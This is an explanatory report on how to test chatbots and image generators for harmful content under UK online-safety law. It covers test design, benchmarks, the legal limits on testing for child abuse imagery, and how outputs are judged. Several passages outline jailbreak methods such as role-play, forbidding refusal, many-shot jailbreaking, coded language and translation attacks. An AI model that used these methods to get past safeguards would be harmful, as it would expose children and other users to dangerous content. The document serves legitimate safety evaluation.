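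How prompts reach the system also matters. For its research on search and generative AI tools in summer 2026, Ofcom planned to use paid developer interfaces, which suit large numbers of automated queries. For its study of ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and the companion service Talkie, it planned to create accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17 and for adults. Its researchers would examine sign-up, safety features and controls as well as the chatbots' answers.

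A provider may apply stricter settings to accounts registered to teenagers. A developer interface may not have an account age, so the tester can only state an age in the conversation. A low rate of harmful responses on a teenage account may show that the settings work, provided that real teenagers give their true age when they sign up. Testers should also try an adult account on which the user mentions being 14.

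### What to count

A rate also needs a unit. The tester can count harmful responses, conversations that contain at least one harmful response, or users who encounter one.

Suppose 50 fictional users each have 4 conversations, and the chatbot gives 10 replies in each conversation. That makes 2,000 responses and 200 conversations. If 30 responses are harmful, and they occur in 12 conversations belonging to 8 users, the three rates are:

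- 30 in 2,000 responses, or 1.5%
- 12 in 200 conversations, or 6%
- 8 in 50 users, or 16%

A developer who wants a low number will choose the first, and a campaigner will probably choose the last. For suicide instructions, the conversation is usually the most informative unit, because a single answer can do serious damage and the user does not need the instructions twice. For depression content, the number of replies in each conversation that contain it also matters.

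Whatever the unit, the tester has to judge each response in context. For illegal content on social media, Ofcom expects moderators to read as many of the preceding messages as they need to understand the thread, but no more, to protect privacy. Testers don't need that limit when the conversations are invented.

Testing long conversations is expensive, and the results are easy to dismiss. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after more than about 20 exchanges, because ordinary users do not have such long conversations. That may have been true of general assistants in 2024, but it is a weak excuse for companion chatbots, which people often talk to for hours. Single-prompt tests would miss a chatbot that gives good advice at first but starts agreeing with the user's despair after an hour.

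### Scenarios

Ofcom describes three common testing scenarios. In ordinary use, the tester sends harmless prompts to see whether the model produces harmful content anyway. Ofcom's example is Google's AI search summaries, which once told users that eating rocks could be healthy. In deliberate misuse, the tester imitates someone who wants harmful content, such as a fraudster looking for a script. In the third scenario, the tester tries to get round the safety filters, for instance by misspelling words or using coded language.

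The scenarios can give very different rates for the same system. If a tester ran 1,000 prompts of each type and got harmful answers to 2 in ordinary use, 30 in deliberate misuse and 120 in attempts to get round the filters, the rates would be 0.2%, 3% and 12%. Pooling them would give 5.1%, but that figure would change if the tester wrote more prompts of one type, so the rates should stay separate. The last two are attack success rates, because those prompts were deliberate attempts to obtain harmful content.

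A company can dismiss test results more easily when the scenario is described vaguely. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Meta's chatbots would join in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the testing manipulative and said it did not represent how most people use the chatbots, though it changed its products after seeing the findings. Its objection would be reasonable if the newspaper had claimed to measure how often children encounter such content, but it doesn't address whether a determined 14-year-old could get it.

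To choose ordinary-use scenarios, a tester needs to know what people do with chatbots. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, Ofcom found that over half of children who use them do so for homework or hobbies, and that 9% of users aged 8 to 17 have used them for company or someone to talk to. The test should therefore include both homework and companionship. But a tester can't use the 9% to decide how many prompts should be about loneliness, because those children may account for far more than 9% of the time spent chatting.

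For the other two scenarios, red teams use several kinds of adversarial prompting. They may tell the model to begin its answer by agreeing, or forbid it to refuse. They may ask it to play a character, bury the request in irrelevant material, or interrupt one task with another. In "many-shot jailbreaking", the prompt contains a long invented dialogue in which an assistant willingly answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. Anthropic, which identified the technique, found that it was more likely to work once the number of exchanges passed a certain point. Ofcom notes that models that resist single techniques often fail when testers combine them.

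A test that uses only one technique is therefore likely to understate what a determined user could get. Even a good test probably will. An expert interviewed by Ofcom said that people with bad intentions may spend hours on one attempt, changing their approach with every reply, and few tests have the budget for that.

### Personas, including children

A persona is an invented user whom the tester imitates. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, which describes the rules behind a widely used benchmark, starts from a set of personas who might write hazardous prompts.

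Under the Act, the most important characteristic is often age. Ofcom's 2024 paper describes a fictional test for eating disorder content that uses two child personas. One child is interested in exercise, food and celebrities, and might come across such content by accident. The other already has an eating disorder and looks for the content using code words that online communities share. A chatbot that is safe for the first child could be dangerous for the second. The test also varies the personas' age and gender.

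To check whether the system treats children differently, the tester can send the same prompts with only the user's stated age changed. If 500 prompts about dieting produce 15 harmful answers for a 25-year-old persona and 14 for a 14-year-old persona, the system has hardly responded to the child's age. If the tester also rewrote the prompts to sound younger, they couldn't tell which change caused a difference in the results.

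It is hard for adults to write prompts that sound like a child's. Their idea of how a 13-year-old writes may be several years out of date, and children in trouble often don't name the problem. The Children's Register is one source of evidence on how children encounter each kind of content. Ofcom has also published the questions it asks 13- to 17-year-olds about harmful content, so that other organisations can hold similar discussions. Children should not run the prompts themselves, because some of the answers will be harmful.

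Each additional variable multiplies the number of prompts a test needs. Three scenarios, 4 personas, 2 languages and 2 media make 48 combinations. At 50 prompts per combination, a single category of harm requires 2,400 prompts, and 50 is still too few to detect a rare failure in any one combination. Most testers will have to drop some combinations, and they should report which ones they dropped.

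### Languages and media

Test results in English are weak evidence of how a model behaves in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks, points out that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Researchers have also got past a model's safeguards by translating unsafe English requests into languages for which it had little training data.

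Models' weaknesses can also differ between widely spoken languages. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested four advanced models in US English and Mexican Spanish, using the same 363 adversarial scenarios in text alone and in text combined with other media, and found that the models' weaknesses depended on the language. Differences in the wording of the attacks can't easily explain this, because the scenarios stayed the same. If a tester writes new prompts for each language, differences in the results may come from the prompts rather than the language.

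Slang and coded terms seldom survive translation. The safety company ActiveFence used native speakers with local knowledge to write or translate prompts in seven languages. Its Bengali hate speech prompts drew on phrases that Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists use against Hindus, which a translator working from an English list would have missed. A tester could use translated prompts to compare languages, and add prompts by native speakers to find failures specific to each one.

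A service in the UK should at least test the languages in which it has many British users. The Act protects a child who chats in Polish as much as one who chats in English.

Whether an output falls in a category can depend on its medium. Text alone is not pornography under the Act, so only a system that can produce images, audio or video needs a test for it. For suicide and self-harm, Ofcom's guidance treats synthetic images, video and audio like real ones. A system that accepts pictures needs test prompts that include them, because a user might upload a photograph and ask for a changed version. Audio and video take longer to review than a paragraph of text, so a tester with a fixed budget will review fewer outputs and may miss more of the harm.

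### Where the prompts come from

Experts in a harm know how it looks in practice, and are likely to know the latest code words and the indirect ways in which people approach the subject. ActiveFence's researchers on child safety, suicide, hate speech and misinformation together wrote over 20,000 prompts. But experts are expensive. OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, each for 10 to 40 hours, apparently at around $100 an hour, which implies a total of $50,000 to $200,000. An expert may also overlook a failure outside their specialty. For example, an expert in eating disorders may miss a diet plan that is dangerous only for someone with diabetes.

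Crowdworkers, whom companies recruit online for short paid tasks, cost less and bring a wider range of everyday language. Anthropic paid 324 of them $15 to $20 an hour and collected nearly 40,000 prompts in eight months, about 120 each. Crowdworkers are less likely to know specialised terms, and people who are paid to produce many prompts tend to repeat what worked before.

A variation is to pay outsiders for each weakness they find, as Snap, which makes Snapchat, did with its AI features. The scheme started from about a hundred descriptions of images that Snap's rules prohibit. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the successful hackers knew little about AI and relied on creativity and persistence. Such a scheme can't measure how often attempts succeed, because participants have no reason to report the ones that failed.

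Language models can write thousands of prompts in an hour. Ofcom cites research by Perez and colleagues in which model-written prompts compared well with human-written ones for diversity and complexity. But a model asked for variations may return the same request in slightly different words, and near-duplicates add much less information than the same number of distinct prompts. A model may also refuse to write the most harmful prompts, or not know slang that appeared after its training.

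Coded language deserves particular attention whatever the source, because a filter that recognises only common terms would do well on a test that used only those terms. When the Network Contagion Research Institute tested search engines for Ofcom, its researchers entered both common terms for self-injury and the cryptic phrases online communities use to hide their meaning. According to STV News' *Search engines can be ‘one-click gateways’ to harmful content, Ofcom warns*, 22% of the links they analysed led to content that glorified or gave instruction in self-harm, suicide or eating disorders.

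A fixed benchmark saves the work of writing prompts and lets a developer compare its model with others. It cannot adapt to what the tester discovers, and it becomes less useful if its prompts appear in a model's training data. Its designers also chose its categories, which may not match the legal ones.

For a targeted evaluation, it is sensible to have experts write a few hundred prompts, use a language model to vary them, and run a benchmark as a separate check. Incidents on the developer's own service are another good source of prompts, since they show what harmful content users have already obtained.

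### How a benchmark's categories differ from the law's

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes over 24,000 prompts, with 12,000 public for practice and 12,000 private for the official test. The prompts cover twelve hazards and mainly represent malicious or vulnerable users, so the benchmark is a poor guide to ordinary use. A group of language models judges whether each response violates the standard. Testers can run the benchmark on a bare model or on a system with its filters, according to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*.

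Four of the twelve hazards concern crime: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice. Several of the twelve resemble categories in the Online Safety Act, but few match one exactly.

| AILuminate hazard | Nearest UK category | How they differ |
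|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content | One hazard covers three kinds of primary priority content |
| Sexual content | Pornography | The UK definition excludes text on its own |
| Nonviolent crimes | Fraud, drugs and other kinds of illegal harm | One hazard covers several kinds that providers must assess separately |
| Hate | Hate offences; abuse and incitement to hatred | One hazard covers both illegal and legal content |
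| Intellectual property; defamation | None | The Act's illegal content excludes intellectual property offences, and defamation is a civil matter |
| None | Bullying; dangerous stunts; body stigma; depression | The benchmark has no separate hazard for these |

The first row matters most for children. In the short definitions published by the AI Alliance, the suicide and self-harm hazard covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse suicide, self harm, and eating disorders". If the official prompts were spread evenly over the hazards, there would be 1,000 for this one. Suppose a model gives violating answers to 30 of them, or 3%. If 6 of those answers come from 600 prompts about suicide and self-harm, and 24 come from 400 prompts about eating disorders, the rates are 1% and 6%. A provider that used only the 3% figure in its children's risk assessment would miss the higher rate for eating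 disorders.

The tester could fix this by sorting the prompts into the UK's categories, but only for the 12,000 public prompts, because outsiders cannot see the private ones. Developers may also have used the public prompts to prepare their models.

The benchmark's verbs, "enable, encourage, or endorse", are also closer to the children's definition, under which intention is irrelevant, than to the test for illegal content. They do not cover what the sender meant, so a violation in the hate or suicide hazard is not evidence that a response would be illegal.

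MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* acknowledges that today's benchmarks were largely built for English text. MLCommons has since made AILuminate available in French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. It has also released a draft version that uses adversarial prompts to measure how much worse a system does under attack. Some of the draft's prompts combine text with an image. According to MLCommons, the draft is in English only, each test is a single exchange, and the automated judges make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026.

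AILuminate was designed to compare chatbots for customers in many countries, and it still gives developers an inexpensive warning that something is wrong. But a provider that needs a figure for a particular duty under the Act will have to write its own prompts, or at least choose and relabel existing ones.

### Ofcom's costed example

Ofcom's 2024 paper shows how the choices fit together in an example eating disorder test, which uses a fictional service and fictional results. In the example, a large social media service used mostly by children is considering a chatbot that produces text and images.

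The service brings in an outside specialist in child safety and eating disorders to work with its own staff. The team agrees on a definition, uses Ofcom's draft guidance to collect examples of content that does and does not meet it, and reviews past incidents on the service. The team also asks the model's developer about known weaknesses, decides to cover anorexia, bulimia and binge eating disorder, and draws up its personas. It writes the first prompts by hand, using several adversarial techniques, and then uses a language model to vary them to make 10,000.

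Automated classifiers check the responses, and the team calculates attack success rates overall, by content type and by technique. In the story, the chatbot produces distressing images more readily than distressing text, and role-play prompts work especially well. The service adds filters on prompts and outputs, shares its report with the developer and with support groups, and doesn't release the chatbot until the filters are in place.

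Ofcom estimates that this would take 12 people a total of 143 working days. The table rearranges its figures by role.

| Stage | AI specialist | Harm specialist | Technologists | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Objectives and scope | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Scenarios | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Running the prompts | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
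| Writing the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 38 | 33 | 72 | 143 |

Running the prompts takes ten technologists five days each, by far the largest item. Work before the first prompt is run takes another 43 days, or 30% of the total. Ofcom gives no figure in pounds, but at an assumed £500 a day the exercise would cost £71,500, or about £7 a prompt. Ofcom leaves out computing costs, which it expects to be small for most services, and the cost of fixing any problems the team finds.

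The estimate is for a service's first exercise on one category of harm. Repeating it for all four kinds of primary priority content would take 572 days if each exercise took as long as the first, although Ofcom expects the cost to fall with practice. The same design could not simply be extended to CSAM, because a successful prompt would create illegal material. Ofcom had little real evidence to check its estimate against, since no firm publishes the full cost of its red teaming, and it asked readers whether the figures resembled their own experience. The largest red-teaming efforts are much bigger. Meta used 350 people to red team Llama 2, which it released in 2023.

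Few small companies can spare 143 days. Ofcom thinks that even one person testing for a handful of harms can learn something useful. Today's language models can do much of the work that the estimate assigns to ten technologists, so a small team would do better to save time there than on the definition or the specialist's advice. The team will learn more from 300 prompts based on a clear definition than from 10,000 variations on prompts that nobody has checked against the law.

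## Testing for material that is illegal to create

A developer can't measure how often an image model produces CSAM by running test prompts, because each success could be a crime. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, it is an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, even if a computer produced it. A tester whose prompts succeeded would have made illegal images and would probably possess them as well.

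Wanting to make a model safer is not a general defence. The 1978 Act protects people who need to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and section 214 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* added a defence for Ofcom. A developer could argue that its tests prevent crime, but it might have to do so in a criminal court. In a supplementary *Delegated powers memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office accepted that the law blocks companies from this kind of testing or exposes them to significant legal risk.

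Charities face the same obstacle. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), which finds CSAM online and gets it removed, discovered chatbot pages that displayed images of known victims. It could not check whether the chatbots themselves generated CSAM, because this was outside its legal remit.

Testing for other material raises similar problems, but the difficulty varies. The table shows the legal position in England and Wales.

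| Material | What is an offence | Testing possible without special authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic sexual images of children | Making or possessing them | Indirect tests only |
| Drawings and cartoons of child sexual abuse | Possessing them | Indirect tests only |
| Advice on how to abuse children | Possessing it | Checks for refusals, without keeping any answers |
| Extreme pornography, such as realistic sexual images of life-threatening violence | Possessing it | Mostly indirect tests |
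| Intimate images of adults without their consent | Creating, requesting or sharing them | Direct tests with adults who have consented |

The last row is the easiest to test because the crime depends on consent, which a model can't detect. Suppose 20 adult volunteers each provide 10 photographs and agree to let a tester ask the system to undress them in the images. If 16 of the 200 requests succeed, the attack success rate is 8%, and nobody has broken the law. The rate may not apply to celebrities, since some systems block famous faces.

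### The technology testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence covers testing whether a technology could be used to create prohibited material, and investigating whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. Section 112 lists the offences the defence can apply to.

The original bill provided only for testing related to child sexual abuse. In November 2025 the government widened the power to include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version would also cover text, such as advice on grooming techniques.

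Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers a power. Nobody has the defence until ministers have made regulations and authorised a tester. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have published even draft regulations, so a developer that generates CSAM in a test today has no more protection than it had before the Act.

The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. Ministers could also authorise people in their own departments. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body, expects "a small number of organisations" to qualify, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. AISI is working with the Home Office on the conditions these organisations will have to meet.

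Before making the regulations, ministers must consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on the parts that concern devolved law. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the regulations. Individual authorisations won't need a vote because, according to the Home Office, the list of testers may change quickly and the conditions will be technical. The regulations can require testers to pay fees, allow ministers to suspend testers, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

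AISI wants the conditions to prevent material from leaking, set clear limits on testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. A developer would also need to know where it may store the test outputs, how soon it must destroy them and whether it may use them to train a filter. If the model runs on rented servers, their owner may need legal protection too.

The list of offences in section 112 also has a gap. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reports that several new pornography offences took effect on 6 November. The list includes the offence on strangulation and suffocation, but not those on sex between relatives or sexual activity with a child under 16. A realistic AI-generated image of a child could fall under both a listed and an unlisted offence. An authorised tester could then use the new defence against the listed charge, but would have to prove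 a "legitimate reason" for possessing the image to answer the unlisted one. Ministers can close the gap by adding the missing offences to the list.

### The image-generator offence

The Act makes it a separate offence to make, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, or to adapt something into one. The offence is in section 72 for England and Wales, section 73 for Northern Ireland and section 74 for Scotland, none of which was in force on 25 August 2026. The generator can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and directors who consent to a company's offence can also be guilty.

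The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the intended targets as offenders who take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. The IWF found a webpage with links to such models, featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

According to the factsheet, the offence won't criminalise AI developers. The wording mostly supports this, because a general-purpose image model is not "made or adapted for" abuse images merely because someone can use it to produce them. The Children's Commissioner for England's *CCo Parliamentary Briefing Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) supported an amendment to widen the offence to every image generator capable of producing CSAM. That might have made many popular models illegal. It would also have given developers a strong reason to find out whether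 their models could produce CSAM, but no lawful way to do so.

A careless tester could still commit the offence. Testers can measure how easily offenders could misuse a downloadable model by training it further and seeing what it then produces. A tester who did this for CSAM would be adapting a model for the forbidden use. Even a file of prompts designed to obtain CSAM might count as information that facilitates its creation, although no court has yet considered the point.

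Ofcom has its own exemption, which protects its members and staff, people it engages, and anyone who assists it with its online safety functions, provided they act for the purposes of those functions. A contractor testing a chatbot for Ofcom would therefore be protected. A developer testing its own model for its own risk assessment probably would not be, even though Ofcom enforces the duty to assess risk. The intelligence agencies have a similar exemption, and there is a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

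### Testing indirectly

Until the testing defence is available, developers have to infer what a model would do from evidence they can lawfully collect. AISI calls the methods most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect".

A developer can check its training images against lists of known CSAM. The lists contain hashes, short codes calculated from each file, so the developer can find matches without looking at the images. *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (IWF, 2026) reports that the IWF's own list has over 3 million hashes. The charity also supplies lists of web addresses to block.

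The check assumes that a model trained without CSAM cannot produce it. This may be false, because image models routinely combine things that never appeared together in their training data. The check also misses images that aren't on the list. If a collection contains 1,000 illegal images and the list includes 600 of them, the developer will remove 600, and a second scan will find nothing even though 400 remain. In a joint protocol for developers and sites that host models, AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn describe the reliable detection of CSAM in training data as an unsolved problem.

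The check can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a few illegal images among billions may have had little effect on what the model can generate. They still need to be removed and reported, since possessing them is an offence.

**Checking refusals and filters.** The tester disconnects the image generator, then sends text requests to the rest of the system. The system either refuses each request or lets it through without producing an image. This method assumes that the requests that get through are the ones that would have produced CSAM.

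Suppose 40 of 2,000 test requests (2%) get past the first filter. The image model might have failed to draw some of them, or a second filter might have caught the pictures, so the share of requests that would have given the user an illegal image could be much lower than 2%. The rate for determined users could be much higher if the test did not include coded language, uploaded photographs or requests spread over several messages.

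A tester can reduce the first uncertainty by running the same kind of test on a lawful category. For example, if 40 requests for pornography featuring adults get past the text filter and 30 of them produce it, the success rate after the filter is 75%. Applying that rate to CSAM would lower the 2% figure to 1.5%. This assumes that the image model treats both categories alike, which may be false if the developer has trained it much harder to avoid CSAM.

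Testing a chatbot's text answers has its own legal risk, because keeping an answer that explains how to abuse a child could be an offence. A tester should therefore have software record only whether the system refused and discard the rest, although saving whole conversations is usually good practice. The list in section 112 also includes the offence of sending indecent messages over a public network, so ministers may have thought that some prompts or answers could be illegal to send. A developer needs legal advice before running even a text test.

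**Checking separate abilities.** The tester checks whether an image model can draw adults in sexual scenes, and separately whether it can draw children in ordinary ones. Both sets of pictures can be lawful if the adults are fictional and clearly look like adults. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives that impression, so young-looking adults are too risky to include.

If the model can draw both children and sexual scenes, the tester infers that it could combine them. This inference fails if the developer has successfully trained the model not to. If the model can't draw sexual scenes at all, the tester infers that it can't produce CSAM. This second inference is fairly good for a system that runs only on the developer's servers, but much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because an offender can train it to draw such scenes.

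This test can't produce a rate at which a model would generate CSAM. If a model succeeds with 90% of the adult prompts and 99% of the prompts for ordinary pictures of children, multiplying the two to get 89% would be wrong, because it assumes that the two abilities operate independently. A safeguard against CSAM is meant to stop the model from combining them.

The three checks are more useful together. If the training data had no matches, the filters blocked nearly everything and the model can't draw sexual content, the risk is probably low. If the filters did well but the model has both abilities, the system depends heavily on them, and the developer should be wary of releasing the model without them. In either case, the developer should report the results of each check and leave the rate of CSAM blank, because readers would take a zero to mean that somebody had measured it.

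Illegal images can also appear by accident, for instance during a test for adult pornography. Before starting, the tester needs a plan to stop the run, avoid copying or forwarding the image, restrict access to it, call a named lawyer, and report it to the police or the IWF. The tester should record the failure without including the image.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The testing defence will allow developers to test but won't require them to. Ministers say it will let companies find and correct weaknesses before release. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying the measures would make AI systems safe "at the source". The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a duty to use the new provision.

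The IWF largely agrees with the NSPCC. It wants an AI bill that would require developers to test systems before release to make sure that nobody can adapt them to generate CSAM. To show how fast the situation is changing, it cites the 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse that its analysts identified in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. These figures are good evidence that offenders have capable tools, but they don't show how many of the videos came from systems that a compulsory test would have stopped.

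In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed a compulsory risk assessment, calling the testing defence "permission, not obligation" in the debate on 2 March (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Her amendment would have made online services assess how likely it was that people could use them to create CSAM, and reduce any risk within 14 days. Companies outside the Online Safety Act would have answered to the National Crime Agency. Another peer argued that a legal duty would also help parents sue companies for damages.

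The minister, Lord Hanson, had said at an earlier stage that the proposal would place "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency. He also thought it would duplicate parts of the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. In March he asked Kidron to withdraw it in favour of the government's own plan to extend the Act to more AI services. Kidron replied that officials had said the plan would cover only chatbots. The Conservative front bench supported her aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet, and what would happen if a company did one badly. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that peers rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121.

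The government is also reluctant to require testing of advanced AI in general. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing on 6 December. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. That argument is weaker for CSAM, which he was not discussing, because many other countries also ban it.

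The charities' strongest argument is that a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already take care. But a duty to test for CSAM directly can't begin until the law allows someone to do the testing, and a small number of authorised organisations might not have the capacity. If 300 image models needed testing each year and five organisations could each test 20, 200 models would go untested. A duty to assess risk, supported by indirect tests, could begin sooner. Neither duty would do much to stop offenders from modifying a downloaded model on their own computers, and AISI accepts that tests before release can't fully prevent this.

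### The EU and the United States

The EU has put more of the responsibility on providers. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by an international network of reporting hotlines, explains a ban that took effect under the EU's AI Act on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems intended to generate CSAM, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards if CSAM is a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A general-purpose image model could therefore break EU law without being an image-generator under the UK offence. Providers will need some kind of test to show that their safeguards are adequate. INHOPE notes that national law may allow authorised testing, so the testing a developer can do may depend on the member state.

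In the United States, federal law bans computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child engaged in sexual activity, and sexual images altered to show an identifiable child. The status of some wholly invented images is less certain than in the UK, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban all virtual images of this kind. Testers still face legal risk, because invented images can still be illegal if they are obscene, and testers cannot be sure beforehand what a model will generate. Federal law does not appear to have an equivalent of the UK's testing defence. It has a narrow defence for someone who possessed fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed or reported them, which might help after an accident but would not help with a planned test.

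### Protecting testers

Indirect tests spare people from seeing the worst images, but someone still has to write the requests, and thinking like an offender for hours can be distressing. Testing for lawful content can also harm testers. A person who spends a week playing a suicidal teenager or looking at realistic violence may need as much support as someone who reviews illegal material.

An employer should tell people what the work involves before they accept it, and let them refuse to work on a category of harm without giving a reason. Short shifts, breaks and access to a counsellor who understands the work are sensible precautions. Freelancers and crowdworkers need the same protection as staff, though they are less likely to get it and may feel unable to turn down a task.

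Software can greatly reduce how much people see. Suppose a test for violent images produces 5,000 pictures. If a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one, judging them all would take nearly 28 hours. If a classifier sorts the clear cases, and people check only the 400 doubtful ones and 200 of those it sorted, the work would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, or 50 minutes each for four people.

Reviewers can also look at images in black and white, at a small size or with parts blurred, and watch videos without sound. These measures make it easier to miss details that decide whether an image falls in a category, so reviewers should be able to enlarge or unblur an image when they can't otherwise judge it. Reviewers will have to wait for the authorisation scheme before viewing CSAM, even with these measures.

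## Judging whether an output is harmful

After a test, a judge has to decide which outputs meet the written definition of harm. The judge can be a trained person, a purpose-built classifier, or a general language model that reads the definition alongside each output. All three make mistakes. When harmful outputs are rare, even a judge that wrongly flags only about 2% of harmless outputs can report a rate of harm far above the true one.

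### Three kinds of judge

Researchers usually treat labels from trained people as the standard and measure software against them. People can follow a long conversation and notice when a joke is really a threat, but they are slow, and some of the work is distressing. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming study at Google DeepMind, collected 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, which took 1,622 hours to label, or about 12 minutes each. At an assumed £15 an hour, labelling 10,000 such conversations would cost about £29,000.

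A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort content into set categories. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Classifiers are cheap to run and nearly always label the same text the same way. But whoever trains a classifier chooses its categories, which may not match the legal ones.

A language model can judge outputs against a definition that the tester writes, so the tester can adapt it to a new legal category by editing the text. It is also cheap to use. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) obtained more than 20,000 judgements for under $10, though mostly from small models. Long conversations and larger models cost more. Some classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also accept a written policy.

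| Judge | Cost | Consistency | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | High | Different people often disagree | Missing coded language; applying their own views; tiredness |
| Purpose-built classifier | Very low | Almost always repeats its answer | Missing harm unlike its training examples |
| Language model with written rules | Low | Usually repeats its answer | Reacting to tone; applying its own idea of harm instead of the rules |

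Ofcom's 2024 paper on red teaming cites OpenAI research in which software labelled content about as well as people with minimal training, but less well than experienced moderators. People who check its doubtful cases should therefore also label a random sample of all the outputs, to measure the software's mistakes.

### Yes-or-no labels and graded scales

Calculating a violation rate requires a yes-or-no judgment on each output, so the simplest method is to ask the judge for one. But then a vague mention of a suicide method and a full set of instructions may each count as one violation. A graded scale separates them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared language models' ratings of chatbot replies with clinicians' ratings, using a scale that distinguished best practice, suboptimal replies with low potential for harm, and replies with high potential for harm.

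Some scales measure whether the model complied with a request rather than whether its output is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used a scale from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance. It counted any score of 3 or higher as harmful, even if the model's instructions would not have worked.

An output can be harmless even if it isn't a refusal. If a user asks for tips on starving herself and the chatbot gives her a balanced meal plan, a judge that looks only for a refusal would count this as a failure. The chatbot may also misunderstand a coded request or reply with nonsense. According to Ofcom, the safety company ActiveFence gives misunderstood prompts and nonsensical replies their own scores on a five-point scale. These replies cause no harm now, but they show that the model didn't recognise a dangerous prompt, and a more capable version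 might answer it.

A reply can open with a refusal and then supply everything the user asked for. Testers should therefore record separately whether the output contains a refusal and whether its content meets the definition of harmful content. They need the record of refusals anyway to measure over-refusal.

A tester needs a cut-off to turn grades into a violation rate. Suppose a judge grades 200 outputs from 1 to 5, and 14 get a 3, 10 get a 4 and 6 get a 5. The violation rate is 15% if grades of 3 and above count as harmful, but 8% if only 4 and 5 do. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a cut-off of 3, while *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors, used 2 on its own five-point scale. The tester should fix the cut-off before seeing results, and tie it to the legal definition by writing an example for each grade. Keeping the grades lets others apply a different cut-off later,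 which isn't possible with yes-or-no labels.

### How much people disagree

Two careful people can apply the same rule to the same output and reach different answers. In the DeepMind study, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". Weidinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and no higher, at 0.47, when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

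Much of the disagreement was about what the rule meant. Raters differed over whether a fictional story that contained stereotypes promoted them, whether a disclaimer excused what followed, and whether the model was to blame if the user had tricked it. A tester can settle these questions in advance by covering fiction, disclaimers and trickery in the written definition.

Raters also disagreed depending on whether they belonged to the group that a conversation targeted. Members of the group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and other raters in 41%. For the rule on stereotypes the gap was smaller, 44% against 41%, and could have been chance. The choice of raters can therefore change a measured rate of hate speech by about a fifth. The higher figure is not necessarily the right one for a legal test, since an offence may require more than content that members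 of the group find hateful. But members were more likely to notice indirect references, so the raters for a hate speech test should include some of them.

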